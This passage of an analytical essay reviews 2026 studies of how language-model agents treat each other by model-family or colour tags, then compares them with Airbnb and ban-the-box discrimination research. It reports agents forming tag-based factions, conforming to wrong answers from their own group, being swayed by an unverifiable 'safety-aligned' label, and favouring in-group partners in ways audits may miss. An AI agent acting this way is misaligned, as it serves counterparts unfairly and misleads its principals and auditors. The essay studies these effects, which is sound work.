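In Weisbuch's simulation, a 70/30 convention arose only when one group already leaned towards high demands. It therefore matters whether language models treat agents with different tags differently before they have learned anything about each other. Three studies from 2026 found that they do, but none had agents bargain over money, so they give only indirect evidence about prices.

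### Three tasks, with and without tags

Del Giudice and colleagues formed groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents, using models from up to five families: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM. All are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In each round, every agent voted and sent its vote, with a short message, to two other agents of its choice. The group succeeded or failed as a whole.

- *Leader Election.* The group had 20 rounds to give one agent at least three quarters of the votes.
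- *Exclusion.* The group had to vote agents out one at a time, until no more were left than the smallest family had at the start. Each removal needed about two thirds of the votes.
- *GPQA-Diamond.* The group answered 198 difficult science questions. For each one it elected a leader, whose answer counted as the group's answer.

The experimenters varied only what they told the agents about each other's models. In some runs, the instructions listed the agents by number alone. In others, they told each agent its own model family, such as "a Qwen agent", and the family of every other agent. In a third version, they gave every agent a false tag naming a family other than its own. For the two games, the experimenters also repeated the true and false versions with colours, such as teal and coral, in place of family names. They ran each combination 50 times.

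### How to measure a faction

Suppose agent 1 sends its vote to agent 2 in five rounds, and agent 2 votes the same way in the next round three times out of five. The link from agent 1 to agent 2 then has a strength of 3/5. In general, for agents i and j,

w(i → j) = (times that j's next vote matched the vote i had sent) / (times that i sent j its vote).

Del Giudice and colleagues first compared the average strength of links between agents with the same tag and between agents with different tags. With nine agents in three equal families and true tags, same-tag links were 2.5 times as strong in Leader Election and 4.7 times as strong in Exclusion. Pairs that never exchanged a message count as zero in these averages, so the ratio rises both when agents follow their own group more and when they write to it more.

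A preference for one's own group doesn't necessarily split a population into camps. So the experimenters also used a standard clustering method, which sorts agents into communities by how often their votes matched and never looks at the tags. To compare these communities with the tags, they calculated the *adjusted mutual information* (AMI):

AMI = (I − E) / (M − E).

Here I measures how much an agent's community reveals about its tag, E is the average value of I expected by chance, and M is the value of I when communities and tags match perfectly. AMI is about 0 if the communities are unrelated to the tags, and 1 if each community consists of exactly the agents that share one tag. Del Giudice and colleagues called a result *factionalism* only if both the links and the communities passed their statistical tests.

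### Factions followed the tags, even false ones

The table gives the AMI for groups in which all families were the same size. The three numbers in each cell are for 9, 12 and 25 agents.

| What the agents saw | Communities compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tags | Real families | 0.08, 0.06, 0.03 | 0.04, 0.05, 0.04 |
| True family names | Real families | 0.53, 0.31, 0.28 | 0.76, 0.62, 0.61 |
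| False family names | Names shown | 0.35, 0.23, 0.24 | 0.69, 0.58, 0.59 |
| False family names | Real families | 0.10, 0.04, 0.07 | 0.13, 0.03, 0.05 |
| False colours | Colours shown | 0.28, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.95, 0.75, 0.84 |

Factions formed in all 24 experiments with family names, even when one family was larger than the others, and in none of the 12 without tags. The factions therefore didn't depend on a majority. When agents had false names, their real families still mattered in only two experiments. Both had nine agents in unequal families, so shuffling the names unavoidably gave all members of one real family the same false name.

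The colour results show that agents can divide along tags without having an opinion about Qwen or GPT. False colours split the groups more sharply than false family names did in Exclusion, but slightly less in Leader Election.

The agents also talked about model families as if they were political parties. In round 9 of one run with false tags, an agent urged others to help "a unified GPT front" beat a coalition led by Qwen agents. In Leader Election, between 59% and 62% of messages named a model family when the tags were true, compared with none when there were no tags.

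Del Giudice and colleagues tested whether agents could recognise their own family without tags, since a model usually finds text from a similar model more predictable. Messages from a model's real family were slightly more predictable to it, whatever tags the agents saw. But the likelihood that a model would adopt another agent's vote, given everything it had read, was higher when the two had the same tag, even if the tag was false. So the models had some information about who was related to whom but didn't form factions around it until they saw a tag.

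However, the tasks may have encouraged factions. In Leader Election, the instructions state that the winner will speak to humans on the group's behalf and pass on their orders, and in Exclusion, each agent has to say whom to remove. Human writing about elections and expulsions often describes parties and blocs, so a model trained on it may turn to family names because the situation looks political. Even the science questions involved an election, whereas a purchasing agent asking for a lower price on hinges is in a very different situation.

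### What the factions cost

Results in the two games varied widely. On average, true tags lowered the success rate from 96% to 81%, and groups with tags needed about 30% more rounds and produced about 55% more tokens, the units of text that models read and write.

| Task | Agents | Success without tags | Success with true tags | Rounds without tags | Rounds with true tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
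| Leader Election | 9 | 100% | 96% | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| Leader Election | 12 | 99% | 86% | 7.2 | 10.5 |
| Leader Election | 25 | 99% | 84% | 7.9 | 10.9 |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% | 89% | 12.0 | 13.9 |
| Exclusion | 12 | 83% | 50% | 17.3 | 18.8 |
| Exclusion | 25 | 8% | 0% | 29.9 | 30.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 9 | 82% | 75% | 8.4 | 11.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 12 | 72% | 64% | 12.6 | 14.5 |

Nine agents elected a leader almost as reliably with tags as without them, but tags cut the success rate of 12 agents in Exclusion by two fifths. The overall fall in success from 96% to 81% leaves out Exclusion with 25 agents, where hardly any group finished in time. If those runs were included, success would fall from 81% to 67%.

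On the science questions, a group failed if its leader gave a wrong answer or if it didn't elect a leader before the deadline. The success rate may therefore have been lower just because more groups ran out of time, so it doesn't show that tags made the answers worse.

Tags can help agents coordinate when the tags point to one obvious solution, but here they seem to have created several rival ones. Agents without tags still had numbers, so they could settle on "agent_0" without any family losing. This harm also differs from that of a 70/30 convention, because nobody gains when a divided group fails at a task that all its members wanted to complete.

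### Whose wrong answer does a model repeat?

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested whether a tag can make a model abandon a correct answer. They used 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and nine tasks, including science questions, logic puzzles and a text version of a test in which people compare the lengths of lines. Each model first answered every question alone. It then saw the questions it had answered correctly again, this time with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The experimenters scripted these participants, so there was no discussion. *Conformity* is the share of these trials in which the model switched to the participants' wrong answer.

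When nobody had a group, conformity was 13.3%. It rose to 16.7% when the seven participants belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they belonged to another group. These figures are averages over three ways of drawing the boundary:

| Groups | Own group gives the wrong answer | Other group gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and green, with no explanation | 16.4% | 4.2% |
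| AI systems and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% (not significant) |
| The model's own family and GPT | 16.4% (not significant) | 6.9% |

Soffer and colleagues compare their results with a similar experiment from 1990, in which people reacted much more strongly. The participants' conformity rose from 32% to 58% with their own group and fell to 8% with another group.

Ten of the 12 models conformed more to their own model family, but the average rise could still be due to chance. This is because of one small Llama model, which conformed in 40.8% of trials without groups, far more than any other model, and less often under every group label. Without it, the rise is statistically significant. But dropping a model after seeing its results is risky, so the finding for one's own family remains weaker than the others. The other family was always GPT, so the fall to 6.9% might partly reflect what the models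 had learned about GPT, and a different rival family might have more or less influence.

The models didn't discount humans in the same way. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may have taught models to take human input seriously, or that models assume unlabelled participants are human. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* tested how eight models chose between a human expert and an algorithm, both by asking whom they trusted and by showing them examples of each one's performance, and found inconsistent biases.

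Ignoring the other group helped the models in this experiment because the majority was always wrong, but the same habit would do harm when the other group is right. One variation partly tested this by having one of the seven participants give the correct answer. When that participant came from the other group, the model's conformity to its own group's wrong answer rose to 21.4%, compared with 16.7% when nobody gave the correct answer. A correct answer from a member of the model's own group made no clear difference to conformity.

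Soffer and colleagues also described participants as "safety-aligned" or not. Conformity to a wrong majority rose to 19.6% when the majority had this credential and fell to 6.2% when it didn't. The credential was only a phrase in the prompt that the model couldn't check, but it influenced the model more than model family did, though group membership still mattered. A certificate in an agent's ID might therefore lead a model to accept claims that the certificate doesn't cover, such as a seller's statement about the quality of its steel.

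A model can also respond to similarity without being assigned a group. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) grouped agents by how similar their personas were, and Soffer and colleagues report that its agents adopted wrong answers more often from similar sources. A free-text description on an agent card could therefore make an agent seem similar or foreign even if the card never mentions its model.

### Does reasoning remove the effect?

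Soffer and colleagues repeated their experiments but asked the models to explain their reasoning before answering. Conformity without groups fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. With groups, it was 8.1% when the wrong answer came from the model's own group and 5.6% when it came from another, but neither difference from 6.7% was statistically significant. Most of the effects of the lone correct participant also disappeared, but for the blue and green groups, small differences remained significant in both directions.

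These results are encouraging, but conformity was also lower overall, which left less room for group identity to affect it. An own-group majority still raised conformity by about a fifth of its starting value, compared with a quarter when the models answered directly. This effect may have persisted but been too small for the test to detect. The tendency to discount the other group shrank much more clearly.

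Del Giudice's experiments give a stronger reason for caution, because their agents also reasoned before they voted, in one case for more than 17,000 characters, and still divided by tag. Several differences could explain this. These agents met repeatedly, chose whom to contact and, in the two games, had no correct answer to work out. A negotiation has all of these features, except that the agents may not be able to choose their counterpart.

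Soffer and colleagues note that deployments often limit reasoning to save tokens, so a low-cost purchasing agent may lack whatever protection reasoning gives.

### Favouritism that an audit could miss

An agent can also favour its own group without doing anything unpleasant to the other group. In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) simulated societies of 20 agents over 500 turns. Half the agents belonged to a group named Kappa and half to one named Tilon. In each turn, one agent met a random partner and chose to compliment it, cooperate with it, offer it an alliance, respond neutrally, criticise it or gossip about a third agent. Each agent had a trust score between 0 and 1 for every other agent, which started at 0.5 and changed by fixed rules. For example, a compliment raised both agents' trust in each other by 0.15, and a neutral response left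 it unchanged.

Lee measured an agent's bias as

bias = average trust in its own group − average trust in the other group.

This gap was close to zero for all six models in the study when agents couldn't see their partner's group. When they could, it ranged from 0.014 for OLMo to 0.100 for Qwen3 and was still growing after 500 turns. The size of the gap depends on Lee's scoring rules as well as on the models, so the agents' choices are better evidence. Qwen3 agents chose compliments and cooperation each about 15 percentage points more often with their own group than with the other group, to which they responded neutrally 30 points more often.

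For example, in two consecutive turns, a Kappa agent with the personality "diplomatic and fair" greeted a Tilon agent neutrally and then complimented another Kappa agent, although it had a trust score of 0.50 for both.

None of the models criticised or gossiped more when the tags became visible, so an auditor who only counted how often agents took each action would see no sign of hostility. Suppose the hinge seller's agent offers a discount to 55% of buyers' agents that run on GPT and 25% of those that run on Qwen. If the two groups are equally large, 40% of buyers get a discount overall, the same as if the agent had offered discounts to 40% of each group. To see the difference, the auditor would have to break the discounts down by tag, so someone must record the tags even if the negotiating agent never sees them.

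The agents' own explanations wouldn't reliably reveal the problem either. When tags were visible, only 7% to 31% of the agents' one-sentence reasons mentioned a group, depending on the model, though this was far more than without visible tags.

Lee also tested whether two changes would affect the bias. The first limited how often agents could cooperate or offer alliances, because research on humans suggests that competition for resources makes groups more hostile. Bias didn't rise significantly in any model, and for OLMo it fell to zero. The second removed most mentions of the tags, so that an agent saw only its own group and its partner's group once each per turn. The models kept between 34% and 80% of their bias, so an ID that appears once at the top of a negotiation might be enough to cause some bias.

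Lee's result without visible tags is not very informative, because Lee assigned the groups arbitrarily and agents had no other way to tell Kappa partners from Tilon partners. The absence of factions without tags in Del Giudice's groups is more informative, because agents from different families wrote differently.

Lee expects meaningful tags, such as the names of organisations, to produce stronger bias than invented ones, but the other two studies don't consistently support this. Soffer's models discounted a blue or green majority more than a GPT majority, and in Exclusion, colours often divided Del Giudice's agents more than family names did. Soffer and colleagues also cite a second paper by Lee, *Toward a Social Psychology of AI* (2026), as further evidence that arbitrary labels can bias how agents treat each other.

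### Copies of the same model

Lee's agents discriminated against copies of the same model. Each simulation used a single model, so a Kappa agent and a Tilon agent differed only in their tags, personality descriptions and past experiences. Wang's team also tested copies of one model. An agent can therefore face discrimination from another copy of its own model if a visible tag puts the two in different groups.

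These agents didn't know that they were copies, and models are bad at identifying their own family. Del Giudice and colleagues asked four models without tags which family they belonged to, 20 times each, and only 28 of the 80 answers were correct. When given a false tag, the models repeated it in 186 of 240 answers and named their real family in 26. Whether an agent sees a counterpart as one of its own will therefore depend largely on what its deployer has told it about itself. A purchasing agent that doesn't know it runs on Qwen has no reason to favor a seller tagged "Qwen" out of loyalty, although it may still have expectations about how Qwen agents behave.

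Soffer's test with model families comes closest to telling a model that it is dealing with its own kind. A Qwen model, for instance, was told that some of the other participants were "Qwen models like you". Its conformity tended to rise, but conformity here meant repeating a mistake the others shared, which is different from cooperating with them. None of these experiments tested whether a model cooperates more or less when told that its counterpart is an exact copy of itself.

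There are reasons to expect either result. In the game with three demands, two copies with the same instructions and memories would usually make the same demand. If each can predict this, both should demand 50, which gives each the highest score when the demands match. But copies acting for a buyer and a seller have opposing instructions, and one might use information about itself to predict when the other will give in, then demand 70.

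More cooperation wouldn't always be good for the principals. If the hinge manufacturer's agent trusts a copy of itself enough to reveal the lowest price it may accept, the furniture maker gains and the hinge manufacturer loses. Two copies could also agree quickly on a mediocre deal that neither company would have chosen.

### How far the evidence reaches

Most of the models in these studies were small. Lee's had 7 to 12 billion parameters and Soffer's had 3 to 72 billion. Del Giudice's were newer, but not the most capable available. None of the three studies tested closed models such as Claude or Gemini. Lee points out that the more intensive training of closed models could suppress or redirect the bias, and that the absence of hostile actions wouldn't prove the bias had gone.

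Results from 20 agents may also not apply to a marketplace with thousands. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) found that interaction can strengthen a model's biases, create new ones or reverse its preferences, and that these effects don't grow in proportion to the number of agents. In larger groups, the factions in Leader Election matched the tags less closely, while the costs mostly increased.

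A model may also react to the experiment itself. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), an open-weight OpenAI model refused to divide points between two named groups in 23.8% of trials. When the experimenters gave it an agreeable or disagreeable personality, it refused in only about 2%. If researchers discard refusals, they lose the cases in which the model declined to discriminate. But a deployed agent almost always has a role, so the lower refusal rate may be more realistic.

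The stakes in Lee's experiment were also unusual, because agents lost nothing by withholding a compliment. Chen found that much of the apparent group effect in earlier experiments came from tasks in which agents lost nothing by showing favouritism. A hinge seller, by contrast, loses a sale if it refuses a reasonable offer because of a tag.

In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024), models decided how much money to send to another player, who might return some of it. Most of the models sent more when the instructions described the other player as a woman rather than a man. A description can therefore affect payments as well as votes and compliments. But the sender made a single decision and faced no counter-offers, so this wasn't bargaining over a price either.

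None of these experiments used a verified agent ID. The tags were plain words in a prompt, and in many runs they were false. Verification may matter less for an agent's first reaction, because the model might receive even a verified ID only as text, such as "verified: runs on Qwen". If an unsupported claim to be safety-aligned can change a model's answers, a verified one probably can too. Verification would matter more over time, because a convention depends on agents rarely misreading the tags.

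All three studies found agents that favour their own group, whichever group that is. Even if this bias carries over to bargaining, it wouldn't directly produce a 70/30 split. If GPT and Qwen agents both demand 50 from their own kind and 70 from each other, every deal between the groups fails until one side learns to ask for 30. In O'Connor's simulations with initially suspicious agents, that side was usually the minority. Mutual favouritism among language models could therefore lead to worse deals for whichever model has fewer users, but none of the studies tested the steps in between.

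## Does an individual record override the group tag?

The hinge seller's agent may know more about a buyer's agent than its tag shows. If the buyer's agent has ordered before, the seller's logs show whether it paid on time, and a reliable payer may belong to a group with a bad reputation. Chen tested whether a language model goes by the individual's record or the group's in such cases. The agents shared out points rather than bargaining. They first built up a history with each other, and Chen then made one agent's conduct conflict with its group's. The study covers fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models, including recent ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

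### Eight agents and ten points

Chen put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, and reshuffled the names for every new set of eight. The agents knew each other by handles, A1 to A8. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. The software added each division to the logs of the agents involved, with the tags attached. After ten rounds, each agent's log held about thirty entries showing who gave what to whom.

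Each agent then made a series of one-off decisions, in separate calls, so that no decision could affect the next. Chen varied whether the agent had its log, whether it saw the candidates' tags, and whether the candidates were familiar peers or strangers. *Favouritism*, F, is the number of points the agent gives to the candidate from its own group minus the number it gives to the other candidate. Two differences separate the tag from the history:

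- effect of the tag = F(tags, no log) − F(no tags, no log)
- effect of history = F(tags, log) − F(tags, no log)

The decision had two versions. In one, the agent had to give away all ten points, as in earlier experiments of this kind. In the other, it could keep any points it didn't give away.

In the free version, the tag alone produced more than 3 points of favouritism on twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models. The median for those twelve was about 6 points, and it fell to about 2 in the costly version. Chen also changed the prompt phrase by phrase to see what caused the large effect. More than half of the free decisions gave everything to one candidate. That share fell to a quarter when Chen deleted the reminder that the agent would "receive nothing either way", and to zero when the agent could keep points. Chen concludes that a free choice encourages the model to act out its group membership.

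History mattered much more in the costly version, where it added the 3.5 to 8 points mentioned earlier on most of the OpenAI models.

| Model | Tag, free version | Tag, costly version | History, costly version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| o3 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 7.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
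| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

In the free version, history seemed to add almost nothing on many models, because the tag had already led them to give most of the points to the agent's own group, and that share could not rise much further.

The effect also applied to agents with no history. Chen added one line to the log to report that two strangers, one from each group, had joined but had not yet interacted with anyone. GPT-4.1 mini favoured the stranger from its own group by 3.5 points more than it had without a log, nearly the same increase as for peers it had played with. Thirteen of the fifteen OpenAI models extended their favouritism to strangers.

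GPT-5.6 Terra and a sister model, Luna, reached their maximum bias after two rounds of history, while others were still becoming more biased after ten. The size of the effect also depended on the wording of the prompt. When Chen rewrote the costly task in plain prose, the history effect on GPT-4.1 mini fell from 3.8 points to zero. The effect stayed above 2 points under all four wordings on only nine models, generally the stronger ones, and Chen makes the full claim only for those.

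### Agents copied what they had watched

After ten rounds of mutual favours, an agent might have become loyal to its group, or it might just be copying the agents around it. To find out which, Chen replaced the real logs with three scripted versions. Each group favoured itself in the first, everyone split the points evenly in the second, and the agent's own group favoured the other group in the third. A loyal agent should still prefer its own group after reading the third script.

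None of the models did. After the even script, favouritism was between 0 and 1.6 points on every model. After the script in which the agent's group favoured outsiders, all eighteen models favoured outsiders too, by between 0.8 points (GPT-4.1 nano) and 9 points (GPT-5.6 Terra).

In a fourth script, each group still favoured itself overall, but the particular insider and outsider whom the agent would have to judge did not fit that pattern. The insider had given the agent 0 to 2 points out of 10 every time, and the outsider had given it 8 to 10. The table shows favouritism towards the agent's own group after each script, so a negative number means that the outsider got more.

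| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours outsiders | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 5.8 | 0.5 | −5.3 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.2 | 1.2 | −8.1 | −5.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 | −0.2 |
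| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models rewarded the generous outsider, but the four smallest gave more to the insider who had repeatedly shortchanged them. A company that uses a small model for purchasing may therefore get an agent that ignores a supplier's good record.

For the decisions in this table, the agent saw only the candidates' handles and had to find their groups in its log. When Chen displayed the tags next to the handles, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o moved back towards favouring their own group. In these mid-sized models, the record outweighed the tag only narrowly, so the outcome could depend on how prominently an ID displays the tag.

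The conflict between the individual record and the group tag was also unusually clear. Nobody knows how much weight a model would give a good but imperfect record, such as a supplier delivering on time nine times out of ten, against a bad group reputation.

### The models that split evenly

In the ordinary experiment, GPT-6 Astra looked free of bias. It split the points 5/5 in 590 of 592 replies, with or without tags. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 also split evenly throughout.

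Astra nevertheless showed 5.6 points of favouritism, about as much as GPT-4o, after reading the script in which each group favours itself. Chen then gave it only part of that script. Favouritism was 0.2 points when Astra saw only its own supposed past choices and 5.0 when it saw only the choices of others. Chen attributes this to Astra copying the agents around it. In the ordinary experiment, Astra began with even splits, so the history it then saw contained no favouritism to copy.

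An auditor who tests a model only among copies of itself could therefore miss a bias that appears when the model joins a market where agents already favour their own. Sonnet 5.5 behaved much like Astra, but Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards outsiders and barely copied favouritism. Chen suggests that some models have a built-in reluctance to favour their own side. That would be useful in a negotiating agent, but the evidence comes from one model and eight small societies for each test.

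### Hiding the tag from an agent that remembers

When Chen hid the group tags but left the familiar handles, many models still favoured their own group because the agents recognised individual candidates. When Chen gave the same candidates new handles, which the agent couldn't look up in its log, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. Earlier researchers had taken favouritism with hidden tags as a sign of lasting group bias.

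When the tags were visible, fresh handles made almost no difference for 11 of the 15 models. Agents needed only the tag to apply everything they had seen of the group.

Deleting the words "runs on Qwen" from an agent's message today achieves little if the seller's logs from last month list the agent as a Qwen agent. To judge the agent by its conduct alone, the seller's model would need a record without those tags.

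### Does one agent's misconduct hurt its group?

Individual records would do little to protect honest Qwen agents if a single dishonest one made sellers distrust them all. Chen tested whether distrust spreads this way by adding a scandal to the logs, in which a member of the agent's own group cheats. The cheat's share of the points fell to zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. Giving to the group's other members changed by less than 1 point on 14 models.

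The tag still had some influence. Several smaller models and o3 gave 1 to 4.3 points more to a cheat from their own group than to an outsider who had done the same thing.

The group did suffer when more of its members took part. In another script, two members of the agent's own group targeted it for five rounds while the rest went along with them. On 12 of the 15 models, the agent then withdrew from the whole group and kept most of its points. On 14 models, a public reprimand of the two offenders by the other members did more to repair this than an apology from the offenders or the return of the points. A software firm such as Harrow Agents might protect its other agents' standing by openly suspending one that misbehaves, though Chen didn't test companies or suspensions.

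A good record also didn't protect an agent in every situation. Chen let agents change groups, then had them choose between a familiar member of the old group and a member of the new one. Five models, including Astra and GPT-5.4, kept rewarding old partners who had treated them well. GPT-5.6 Terra gave more to the new group, although in the test with the stingy insider it had followed the individual record more strongly than any other model.

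Newcomers did badly without any hostility towards them. When agents running on 11 models had to choose between an established member and a newcomer, they gave the established member about 9 points and the newcomer about 1. A seller's agent that behaved like this would give its best terms to old customers, which would disadvantage a small manufacturer placing its first order, whatever model the manufacturer's agent runs on.

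### Names and reviews on Airbnb

Chen's agents could lose only points, but some experiments on people have involved decision-makers with real money at stake. For *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy* (2017), Edelman, Luca and Svirsky sent one message each to about 6,400 Airbnb hosts in five American cities, asking about a weekend eight weeks away. They used 20 guest accounts that differed only in name. Ten names were common among white Americans and ten among African Americans, and none of the accounts had a photo or reviews.

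Hosts accepted about 50% of guests with white-sounding names and 42% of those with African American-sounding names. The gap was about the same whether hosts shared their home or rented out the whole place, and whether the listing was cheap or expensive. The prospect of losing money evidently doesn't always stop people from judging others by a group tag. Edelman and colleagues estimate that the median host who turned a guest away lost $65 to $100 in revenue, after allowing for the chance of finding another guest.

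The experiment can't show why the hosts discriminated. The names also suggest social class, and hosts may have disliked the guests or guessed how they would behave. If they were guessing, a review from an earlier host should help, but Edelman and colleagues doubted that reviews would be enough. Every guest starts without one, and prejudice may lead hosts to rate guests unfairly as well as reject them.

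Cui, Li and Zhang tested this in four experiments on Airbnb between 2016 and 2018 (*Reducing Discrimination in the Sharing Economy with Reviews*, 2019). In the first, half of the guest accounts had no reviews and the other half had one positive review each, all written by the same host.

| Guest's profile | White-sounding name | African American-sounding name |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 47.9% accepted | 28.8% accepted |
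| One positive review | 56.2% accepted | 58.1% accepted |

A single review removed a gap of 19 percentage points. In the second experiment, even a review that was not positive shrank a gap of 21 points until it was no longer statistically detectable. A review with no text also reduced the gap significantly. But when guests without reviews described themselves as tidy and friendly, the gap remained at about 13 points.

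The economics blog post *Reducing Discrimination with More Information* (Marginal Revolution, 2019) concludes that dislike of a group is weak and that statistical guessing is common. The positive review fits this conclusion well. The blank review fits less well because it gives no information about whether the guest was tidy, though it does show that another host accepted the guest and wrote no complaint. Cui and colleagues suggest that a blank review may also encourage hosts to copy other hosts, in which case the hosts behaved a little like Chen's agents.

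The experiments were fairly small, averaging about 450 hosts each (1,801 in total), and each divided its hosts among four combinations of name and review. With groups that small, a remaining gap of 10 points could easily go undetected. The finding that a positive review helps is solid, but the claim that other reviews remove discrimination altogether is less certain.

### When employers could no longer ask

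While a review adds information about an individual, "ban the box" laws remove some by forbidding employers to ask about criminal convictions on a job application. Employers can still check later, but by then they have met the applicant. Supporters hoped the laws would help Black men in particular, since they are more likely to have a conviction.

Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after ban-the-box laws took effect there in 2015. They sent the applications in pairs, one with a distinctively white name and one with a distinctively Black name, and randomly chose which applicants had a felony conviction.

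Employers who asked about convictions called back 8.2% of applicants with a conviction and 13.4% of those without, according to *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in field experiments. The same employers hardly distinguished by race. They called back 10.7% of Black applicants, and the rate for white applicants was only 0.8 percentage points higher. After ban-the-box legislation removed the question, the rate for Black applicants was 10.4% and the gap grew to 4.4 points. White applicants with convictions gained the most from the change, while Black applicants without convictions lost.

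Something else might have changed between the two periods, such as the season or the economy, so Agan and Starr used employers that had never asked about convictions as a comparison. They subtracted any change in the racial gap at those employers from the change at the employers that had to drop the question. An earlier version of the paper, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), also reports that before the laws, employers that didn't ask called back 12.5% of white and 9.4% of Black applicants, while those that did ask treated the two groups almost equally.

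Agan and Starr think that employers guessed who had a conviction and greatly exaggerated the difference between the groups. A rough calculation supports them. Let q_B and q_W be the shares of Black and white applicants whom an employer believes to have a conviction. If a suspected conviction costs an applicant as much as a known one, removing the question should widen the gap by

5.2 × (q_B − q_W) percentage points,

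because a known conviction lowers the callback rate by 5.2 points. Agan and Starr cite an estimate that 25% of Black Americans and 6% of other Americans have a felony conviction. With those shares, the gap should have grown by about 1 point. It grew by 3.6, which would require a believed difference of almost 70 percentage points. The shares describe the whole population, and young men applying for entry-level jobs may differ from it, but hardly by that much.

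Employers also overlooked a better clue. Some applicants had left school without a diploma and later passed the GED, an equivalency test. According to J-PAL, this predicts a conviction much more strongly than race does, yet it made no difference to callbacks. When employers lost the information they wanted, they relied on race, a group tag they already had beliefs about.

The evidence on employment, as opposed to callbacks, is mixed. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, a US Census Bureau working paper, rechecked a study that had found that ban-the-box laws reduced employment among minority men. The result held in one national survey but not in another with a much larger sample. The Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *New national study finds ban-the-box policies generally effective* describes research that found no sign of greater racial stereotyping among public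 employers.

In one variation of Chen's study, agents could see how many points everyone already had. When Chen hid those numbers, GPT-4.1 mini's favouritism towards its own group rose from 4.0 to 6.7 points. The parallel is faint because wealth isn't a record of conduct, but here too, agents relied more on the tag when they had less information about the individual.

### How quickly a record can displace a tag

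Suppose the hinge seller wants to forecast how likely an order is to turn out void. It has seen void orders from 20% of Qwen agents and 5% of GPT agents. A simple forecast combines the group's rate g with the agent's own record of f void orders out of n:

forecast = (kg + f) / (k + n).

Here k is how many deals' worth of evidence the group's rate counts for. The table uses k = 10 and covers agents that have never had a void order.

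| Past orders | Forecast for the Qwen agent | Forecast for the GPT agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| 10 | 10% | 2.5% | 7.5 points |
| 40 | 4% | 1% | 3 points |
| 90 | 2% | 0.5% | 1.5 points |

The record also corrects mistaken beliefs. If the seller wrongly thought that 40% of Qwen agents' orders were void, it would expect 8% from a Qwen agent with 40 good orders. Without a record, it would keep expecting 40%.

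An agent can build up such a record only under a lasting name, such as a persistent pseudonym. If a marketplace gives the furniture maker's agent a new number for every order but still displays its model family, the seller is like an employer who can see an applicant's name but can't ask about convictions. A marketplace that deletes records to protect privacy should therefore also remove the model family tag, because deleting the records alone may increase discrimination.

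The record also has to show whether an agent is reliable without showing how little it will settle for. Under the 70/30 convention described earlier, every Qwen agent's record would show that it had repeatedly accepted 30%. A seller's agent that studied these records would demand 70% from each agent, even without a tag. A record of orders paid and honoured avoids this problem.

### Where the comparison with people is weak

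A seller can learn more about an agent from its group tag than an Airbnb host can learn about a guest from a name, even when the seller already has the agent's individual record. Guests with similar names are separate people with their own habits, but two agents on the same Qwen release run identical weights, so a hidden instruction that works on one will probably work on the other. A new security flaw could make a thousand clean records almost useless overnight, and the seller would then have good reason to check the model version.

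A guest with a good review is also still the same person next month, but a deployer can replace the model behind an agent while keeping the agent's name and record. Sellers would then trust the new model because of what the old one did.

Chen's agents may have followed the record for a different reason from the Airbnb hosts, who want to know whether a guest will damage the flat. In the final decisions, an agent had nothing to gain from choosing a generous partner because the game was over, so it seems to have been repaying past favours. This shows that many models can keep track of individuals and act on what they find, but not that they can use a record to forecast whether an order will go through.

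Chen's tags also differ from race, because Blue and Gold had no meaning before the experiment, whereas hosts and employers had long-held beliefs about race. A tag such as "Qwen" probably falls in between, since models may have read about each other in training.

People and models may also differ in what they accept as a record. Airbnb hosts weren't swayed by guests who described themselves as tidy, but the unproven "safety-aligned" label swayed the language models in Soffer's experiments. A purchasing agent that describes itself as reliable on its agent card might therefore get better terms from another agent than from a human sales representative.

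## Which identity attributes does accountability require?

An agent needs a lasting name for its record, but that name doesn't have to reveal the model the agent runs on or even the company it buys for. Other parts of accountability need other information, so it helps to start by asking, as Flanagan does, why anyone wants to identify agents.

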